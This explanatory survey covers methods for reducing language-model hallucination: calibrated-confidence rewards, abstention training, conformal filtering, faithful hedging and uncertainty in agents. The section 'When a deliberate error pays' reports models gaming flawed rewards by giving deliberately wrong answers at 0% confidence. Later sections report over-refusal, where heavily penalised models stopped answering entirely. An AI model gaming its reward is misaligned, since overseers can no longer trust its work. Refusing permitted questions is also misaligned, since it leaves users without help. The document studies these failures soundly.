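reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

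expected reward = *p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when the model's stated confidence *q* equals its true chance of being right, *p*, and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore does best by reporting *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one candidate answer is 60% likely to be right and another 40%, reporting those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.16.

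*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reward from an exam that penalises errors. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The model states a confidence *q*, and the software submits the answer only if *q* is at least *t*. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a right answer scores 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*². Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for all the thresholds at once.

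### When a deliberate error pays

The squared penalty doesn't work on its own. If a model reports its true probability *p* of being correct, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is therefore to give a useless answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

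The balance between the two terms also matters. If the squared penalty counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence then gets a higher reward, 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested this on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. On multi-step factual questions, the model trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward got 63% of easy questions and 21% of hard ones right. With the doubled penalty, it got 53% and 10%, so it seems to have given up more often on the hard questions. On one set of maths problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. With Damani's weights, accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary reward on both the factual questions and the maths problems.

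The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. When it is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward whenever *p*, the chance that the model's best answer is correct, is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model to predict the next draw from five options with unknown odds, and it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. But on a real set of factual questions, the same reward lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so a flawed reward does not always cause this behaviour.

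### Results against right-or-wrong rewards

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two supplied passages. The researchers removed one or both passages from two-thirds of these questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1.

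The table compares this training with the ordinary reward. The "classifier" rows add a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and the last two columns show averages over five or six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
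|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, classifier | 63% | 7 | 0.66 | 24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, confidence reward | 62% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, right-or-wrong reward | 73% | 26 | 0.47 | 49 | 0.52 |
| Maths, classifier | 73% | 10 | 0.78 | 33 | 0.55 |
| Maths, confidence reward | 73% | 10 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.60 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier separated right maths answers from wrong ones better, but it requires a second large model and did worse on unfamiliar questions.

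Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 9 points instead of 3, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its doubts lowered its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

The confidence reward works less well on obscure facts than the averages suggest. On SimpleQA, it cut calibration error from 88 points to 34, but the AUROC was only 0.60. For example, when asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud), both models gave a wrong name. The model trained on the confidence reward reported 25% confidence, and the other reported 100%. The lower figure is a useful warning, but with an AUROC of 0.60, the model was often about as doubtful of its right answers. On the easier TriviaQA, the AUROC was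 0.73 and the calibration error was 6 points.

On a set of common-sense questions, the confidence reward made calibration worse, with an error of 30 points compared with 9 without it. The model trained without the reward reported near-certainty on every question, and its error was low because it answered 91% of them correctly.

Later work builds on the same reward. Wu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. The model's calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state two confidences, one for its reasoning and one for its answer.

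### Training on the spread of sampled answers

A right-or-wrong label is a noisy guide to confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a label of either 1 or 0, and training has to average over many such labels to recover the 60%. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the label with a smoother target, based on how much the model's answers vary. Their method has three stages:

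1. Sample several answers to each training question and measure their spread.
2. Convert the spread into a probability of error, using a separate sample of graded answers.
3. Train the model to state that probability after a sentence or two of reflection.

The first stage converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the von Neumann entropy of the similarities between the lists. Like semantic entropy, this entropy rises as the answers diverge in meaning, but it also accounts for partial similarity. Two unrelated answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while two with a similarity of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.56 nats.

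The second stage, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve with two parameters. The third stage uses a reward of 1 minus the gap between the stated and target probabilities, counting any gap below 0.05 as 0.05. Leaving the gap unsquared doesn't encourage extreme values here, because the target is a fixed probability rather than a result of 0 or 1.

Jenane and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared their training target with right-or-wrong labels scored with the Brier rule.

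| Method | Calibration error, factual questions | AUROC | Calibration error, school maths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, with written reflection | 34 | 0.66 | 22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward on right-or-wrong labels | 16 | 0.83 | 33 | 0.67 |
| Sampled-spread target | 7 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.67 |

The new target gave much better calibration, even on maths problems unlike the training questions, but no better discrimination. Both versions kept the answers fixed and trained only the confidence, so the comparison does not test Damani's full method, and it covers only one model.

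The two methods need different amounts of labelling and computation:

| | Damani and colleagues | Jenane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong labels | For every response during training | For a separate sample, to fit the curve |
| Sampling for each question | 32 full responses during training | Several answers beforehand, then 16 confidence estimates during training |
| Weights trained | All | Small adapters |
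| Effect of training | Changes answers and confidence | Changes confidence only |
| When in use | One longer response | An answer, then a short second response |

Labels are easy to produce when software can compare an answer with a reference, as in both studies. Jenane's method would help most where grading takes a lot of work, since most of its training questions don't need a known answer. Its training took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, both models can produce a confidence score without answering a question ten times.

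Like semantic entropy, the sampled target does not distinguish a false answer that the model always repeats from a true one that it always repeats. Platt scaling can adjust the target to match the average error rate of such answers, but it does not separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

### Training models to abstain

An older approach, R-Tuning, teaches models to abstain by example. Developers find questions that the model cannot answer, label them "I don't know" and train the model to copy the labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built a version of this by sampling 256 responses to each question and labelling the question "I don't know" if none was right. It compared this with training that gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

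Their training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group has three wrong answers and one abstention. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention, which has a reward of 0, becomes more likely. If the three answers are right instead, the average is 0.75 and the abstention becomes less likely. With a right-or-wrong reward that counts abstentions as wrong, all four responses in the first group would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from that group.

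The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of factual questions, as shares of all questions. The model had no access to documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |

R-Tuning and the three-way reward produced about the same number of abstentions, but those from the three-way reward were much better targeted at questions the model would have got wrong. Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward cut errors by more than half and lost only one right answer per hundred questions. It produced about six fewer right answers per hundred than the right-or-wrong reward. The gap was larger for a Qwen model, with 19% of its answers right under the three-way reward and 29% under the right-or-wrong one.

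A larger penalty for wrong answers makes a model more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems with different penalties.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1 for each error, the model made about five fewer errors per hundred questions and gave one fewer right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 removed only three or four more errors and lost another 25 right answers, about seven for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but such a model would make a poor general assistant. On logic puzzles, a smaller model with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

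Over-refusal is also hard to avoid when one model has to serve users with different needs. Wu and colleagues first stated a random threshold in each training prompt. The threshold had little effect, and the model refused too often even when errors carried no penalty, so they switched to stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success, but their model also responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

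Other studies confirm that the size of the reward for abstaining matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions. The model declined between about 46% and 100% of them, depending on the test and the version of the method, and up to a quarter of its abstentions were mistaken. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward a model for identifying the missing information when it declines, which makes an abstention more useful to the person asking.

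Damani and colleagues suggest that abstention training may stop a model from attempting hard questions during training, so it never learns to solve them. In their comparison, a model rewarded for abstaining had a calibration error of 31 points when later asked for its confidence, compared with 3 for a model trained with the confidence reward. Whether a model answers or abstains shows only which side of one threshold its confidence is on. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths, abstention training gave better results at every penalty above zero. A developer with one known penalty may therefore do better with abstention training, while a stated confidence lets each user choose a threshold.

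### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A model's calibration scores can improve even if it has not learned to recognise its errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions correlated with.

Yax and colleagues had models predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them, without writing any reasoning. They trained adapters and a probe to estimate, from the activations, the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The confidence is therefore a number from the probe, not something the model writes. They tested each model on topics absent from its training questions.

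They also measured consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the options ÷ ln(number of options)

Consistency and accuracy can differ greatly. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from replacing the models' stated confidence with a probe, but the improvement occurred in every model and on every question set.

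On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model reported high confidence on many of the medical questions for which it almost always chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

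The difference seems to depend on how close the test is to the training. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training questions included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test used a different specialty from the one used in training. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence again followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

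The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, confidence still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. They infer that the models learn two skills. The first is detecting how concentrated their own beliefs are, which works on any question. The second is learning from their record which topics they do well on, as an outside observer could, and this skill does not carry over to new topics.

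Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy, since the two had a correlation of 0.81 on medical questions. The study also used small, compressed models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models that write free text might learn something different.

### Errors made with confidence

Calibration training may be limited when a model's confidence depends only on how consistently it answers. If the model answers every question on an unfamiliar topic with complete consistency, it will state the same confidence each time. That confidence may be well calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

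Training a model on graded questions about a topic it often gets wrong, such as drug doses, can teach it to report lower confidence on that topic even when its answers are consistent. But developers need graded questions for every topic on which the model might be confidently wrong, and those topics are hard to identify in advance.

Training a model to admit its faults does not appear to solve the problem either. In a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, confession training worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for hallucinations. Yona and colleagues, who cite the experiment, conclude that a model cannot learn to report an error that it does not represent internally.

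That explanation fits confident errors but probably not every hallucination. When a model gives three different dates for the same birthday, its probabilities contain evidence that it is guessing, and confidence rewards can teach it to report some of that doubt. Confession training may have failed to teach this because admitting a deliberate act is a different skill from noticing ignorance. A model that breaks a rule on purpose may have represented the rule and the decision to break it, but a guess involves no such decision.

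### What developers have said

OpenAI has emphasized changing benchmarks more than any particular training method. In the company's announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that fixing the main benchmarks would encourage developers to adopt new and existing techniques for reducing hallucination. Yona and colleagues at Google say that developers are often unwilling to give up correct answers to reduce errors.

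Researchers at ByteDance and Meta published the confidence reward of Wu and colleagues and the three-way reward in *TruthRL*, respectively. Both papers report experiments on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they are not evidence that either company trains its main chatbot this way. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declines at least a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience at its medium setting, so at least one leading developer has released a model that often abstains. Its scores do not show whether the abstentions result from penalties for errors, a reward for calibrated confidence or some other method.

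## Using uncertainty to abstain, hedge or search

A confidence score reduces hallucination only when a system acts on it. When confidence is low, the system can decline to answer, remove the doubtful part, word the answer more cautiously, search for more information or ask what the user meant. Declining and removing both require a confidence threshold. A threshold of 80% is meant to let few errors through, but if the scores are badly calibrated, far more than 20% of the remaining answers may be wrong.

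### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a sample of graded questions, so it works even with badly calibrated scores. Suppose a developer has 99 graded questions and wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most 10% of new ones:

1. Run the model on the 99 questions and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Give each question a number, which is 0 if the answer was right and the model's confidence if it was wrong.
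3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. Answer a new question only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

The position in the sorted list comes from a formula, where *n* is the number of graded questions:

position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − target error rate), rounded up

With 99 questions and a target of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the model got 30 of the 99 questions wrong, the list starts with 69 zeros, followed by the model's confidence in its 30 wrong answers. The 90th number is the 21st of these, which might be 82%. The threshold would then have let through the nine wrong answers with higher confidence.

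A new question from the same source also has a number, still unknown, that is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system gives a wrong answer only if this number is above the threshold, which puts it in one of the top ten places. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the system would then have to decline many more questions that it could have answered correctly.

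Stricter targets need more graded questions. A 10% target needs at least nine, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the system can meet the guarantee only by declining every question.

The guarantee holds on average over similar questions. A system with an overall error rate of 10% could be wrong on 2% of questions about famous people and 18% of questions about obscure ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that even after conformal filtering, responses were substantially less likely to be correct if their subjects were probably rare in the training text. The guarantee also fails if the new questions come from a different source, for example if the threshold was set on trivia and the new questions are about law.

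### Declining to answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to decide when Google's Gemini Pro should decline a question. The model gave one main answer and ten further samples, and the confidence score was the number of samples it judged to match the main answer.

They tested the method on trivia and on puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, given their other movements that day. The table shows the puzzle results with a 10% target and a threshold set using 3,200 graded examples. The last column is calculated from the other two.

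| Confidence score | Questions declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching samples | 11% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 22% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Both scores met the target, but the system declined twice as many questions when it used word probabilities, which are less informative for long answers. On the trivia questions, which have short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

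The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers a user receives. With word probabilities, the error rate among the answers given was slightly above 10%, although the system met its target. The difference can be much larger. If a system declines 80% of questions and answers another 10% incorrectly, half of its answers are wrong.

The guarantee holds even when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, but it can force the system to decline every question. Suppose the model gets 15 of the 99 graded questions wrong, and all ten samples match the wrong answer each time. The 90th smallest number is then 10, the highest possible score. No new answer can score above that, so the system never answers.

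### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into separate claims and remove the doubtful ones, so a biography with one doubtful date can keep its other information. In their main version, GPT-4 writes an answer and five alternatives, and each claim's score is the number of alternatives that contain it. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

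The first step in setting the threshold is to find, for each graded answer, the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. The cut-off has to be above 2, so the true claim with a score of 1 is removed too. The conformal formula then picks a threshold from the sorted list of cut-offs. At a 90% target, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims, which is a stricter standard than 90% of claims being true.

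Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. The table gives approximate results.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Search-engine questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

For example, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations. The remaining text was still a useful biography, covering his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his university teaching.

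The table shows averages, but the results varied between trials. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Across these splits, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who sets the threshold once, on a few dozen examples, could miss the target by a wide margin.

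### How much of the answer survives

Filters can remove much more in other settings. On medical questions with a 90% target, Cherian and colleagues found that a filter using Mohri and Hashimoto's scores kept only 24% of claims. They raised the share to 39% by learning the best combination of four scoring methods.

They also proposed changing the target for each answer. Their system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that the remaining text contains no errors. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. The reported probabilities were mostly between 50% and 85%, and they matched the actual results well. A 63% chance that a medical answer is fully correct is low, but the user at least knows the risk. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for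 Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts to the prompt, but by changing the threshold rather than the target.

Even when a model is given documents, making its responses more reliable can mean removing most of their content. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on three sets of questions, using systems that search up to three times and base each new search on what they have found. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of responses contained only supported claims. With a filter targeting 95%, this rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left any text in only 10% to 51% of responses.

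An empty response counts as a success here because it contains no unsupported claim. In the combination of model and questions with the most empty responses, only 9.7% of responses had any text left. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all responses contained an unsupported claim, which met the 95% target but amounts to about 29% to 43% of the responses with text. A user who read only those responses would have found the system unreliable.

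The scoring method may explain much of the loss. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by how similar its text was to a retrieved document and how relevant the document was to the question. A claim with the wrong year can be nearly as similar to the document as one with the right year. They also used only 60 questions per dataset, and each model judged its own claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the graded sample doesn't match the answers being filtered. When they set thresholds on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller open models, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. This share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the graded sample restored the guarantee, but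 left many more answers empty.

Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to check whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as a language model asked for a score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger language models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

Deleting a claim can also undermine the claims that depend on it. If a filter removes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer follow. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps which claims depend on which and keeps a claim only if the steps that support it remain. The method assumes that somebody knows these dependencies, which may not be true in practice.

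A model can also make a doubtful claim less specific. If it is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it could say that he was born in Kentucky. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites work by Goren and colleagues in which rewriting claims this way could do better than removing them.

### Matching words to internal uncertainty

A system can also keep a doubtful claim and add a warning. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose that the strength of a model's wording should match its internal confidence. They score a response as follows:

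faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model states flatly that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give another year. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If the model instead says "I think it was 1961" and readers take that to mean a 65% chance, the score rises to 0.95.

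A simple average would give a high score to a model that never hedges if it was usually confident. The study therefore weighted each level of confidence equally, so that a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. It tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, most scores were still below 0.60, and the best was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

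Faithfulness differs from calibration because it compares the wording with the model's own behaviour, not with the truth. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample and states it flatly, its answer is faithful but wrong. A model that says "I'm 60% sure" every time is calibrated if 60% of its answers are correct, but its wording is unfaithful whenever its consistency across samples is above or below 60%. Faithfulness can also be measured for a single answer without knowing the correct one.

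Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that faithful hedging keeps much of the useful information that abstention loses, because the model can give doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding the correct ones along with the errors.

Yona and colleagues accept the objection that confident errors still come without a warning. Post-trained models also often give repeated answers that agree more than their accuracy justifies. A model's stated confidence of 90% could therefore be faithful even if the model were right only 60% of the time. Where graded answers are available, correcting the stated figure would be more useful, even if it no longer matched the model's internal confidence. Faithfulness makes more sense as a target where nobody can check the answers in advance.

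Training may work better than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on responses with suitable hedges, and Yona and colleagues describe its results as promising. They also point out that the training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes, so an example may teach it to hedge on a fact it has since learned. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears. Because hedging phrases have no fixed meaning, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a model uses each phrase consistently by its own standard, instead of relying on how people interpret it.

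### How readers respond

A hedge helps only if readers notice it and interpret it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers with explanations and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The table compares the model's internal confidence with the judgements of people who saw its ordinary explanations.

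| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

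Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They trusted the answers more as the stated confidence increased. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, for example where "I am not sure" came with low confidence. In those ratings, readers' judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalysed existing ratings and did not test a chatbot that chooses its own phrases.

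But the participants' own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Most lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

The models in this experiment are old, and people may have become more sceptical of chatbots since. But a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite, also suggests that hedges can make people rely less on a model's answers.

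### When an agent should search or ask

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or booking a flight. When the model is uncertain, an agent can gather more information itself, whereas a chatbot could only warn the reader.

Suppose an agent would be right 90% of the time after a search, and a search costs 5% of the value of a right answer. Searching is worthwhile only if the agent's confidence in its own answer is below 85%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, describes a system by Han and colleagues that uses a similar rule. The system answers directly if its confidence is above a threshold set on a small graded sample, and otherwise uses tools.

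An agent may need two separately calibrated scores, one for whether to use a tool and another for whether its final answer is right. The survey cites research that found one score can be too high while the other is too low, so a single correction cannot fix both. A needless search wastes time and may bring in misleading text, while skipping a needed one can lead to a hallucinated answer.

Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that current search agents overuse their tools because they don't recognise when they could answer without them. Tests that grade only the final answer can hide this problem, since an agent that searches for everything may score as well as one that searches only when necessary. The difference appears when a search fails or returns a poor source, because an agent without a good estimate of its own confidence may accept whatever it finds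 instead of weighing it against its existing knowledge.

Searching won't help if the doubt is about what the user wants. If somebody asks an agent to book a flight to "Portland", only the user can say whether they mean Oregon or Maine. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. If four goals are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A question is worth 1 bit if every possible reply would rule out two of the goals, and nothing if the reply would be the same for all four. The agent should ask only if the reply is likely to help it use its tools better.

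In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reports several uncertainty scores at every step, along with its reasoning and next action, to help it decide when to ask for clarification. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), another survey, describes a progression from agents that decline when uncertain, to agents that diagnose the cause, to agents that learn which questions to ask. However, an agent that checks every detail with the user saves them little work.

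### How errors build up over many steps

A small error rate matters much more in a long task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a task succeed is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

To finish 90% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

Detecting doubtful steps could greatly reduce an agent's errors. Suppose a detector catches 72% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, as the best probe did for invented names in long answers. If the agent repairs every error the detector catches, its error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.56%, and its chance of completing all 50 steps correctly rises to about 76%. But the average task has only one error in 50 steps, so the detector would raise about five false alarms per task and catch less than one real error. That may be acceptable if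 each alarm triggers a quick automatic check, but not if it interrupts a person.

Real steps are rarely independent. A false fact from an early search can lead to several more wrong steps, as Rehman and Yeh note for multi-step retrieval. But a failed test may reveal an earlier programming error in time to fix it. The 36% figure therefore illustrates how errors build up but doesn't predict how often a real agent will succeed.

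Researchers have tested most measures of uncertainty on much shorter tasks. The table shows the main settings.

| Method | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and probes | Short answers and single long passages |
| Conformal abstention | Trivia questions and puzzles |
| Conformal removal of claims | Biographies, medical answers, maths solutions and answers based on up to three searches |
| Faithful hedging | Short factual questions |
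| Stated confidence | Mostly single questions, but also agents searching for buried evidence |
| Confidence thresholds for tool use | Agents choosing between a direct answer and a tool |

Good results on single answers may not carry over to long tasks, because an agent's confidence has to account for its earlier actions and what its tools return. Some agents score their own candidate plans and follow the most promising one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that these scores act as confidence estimates but that researchers rarely check whether they are calibrated.
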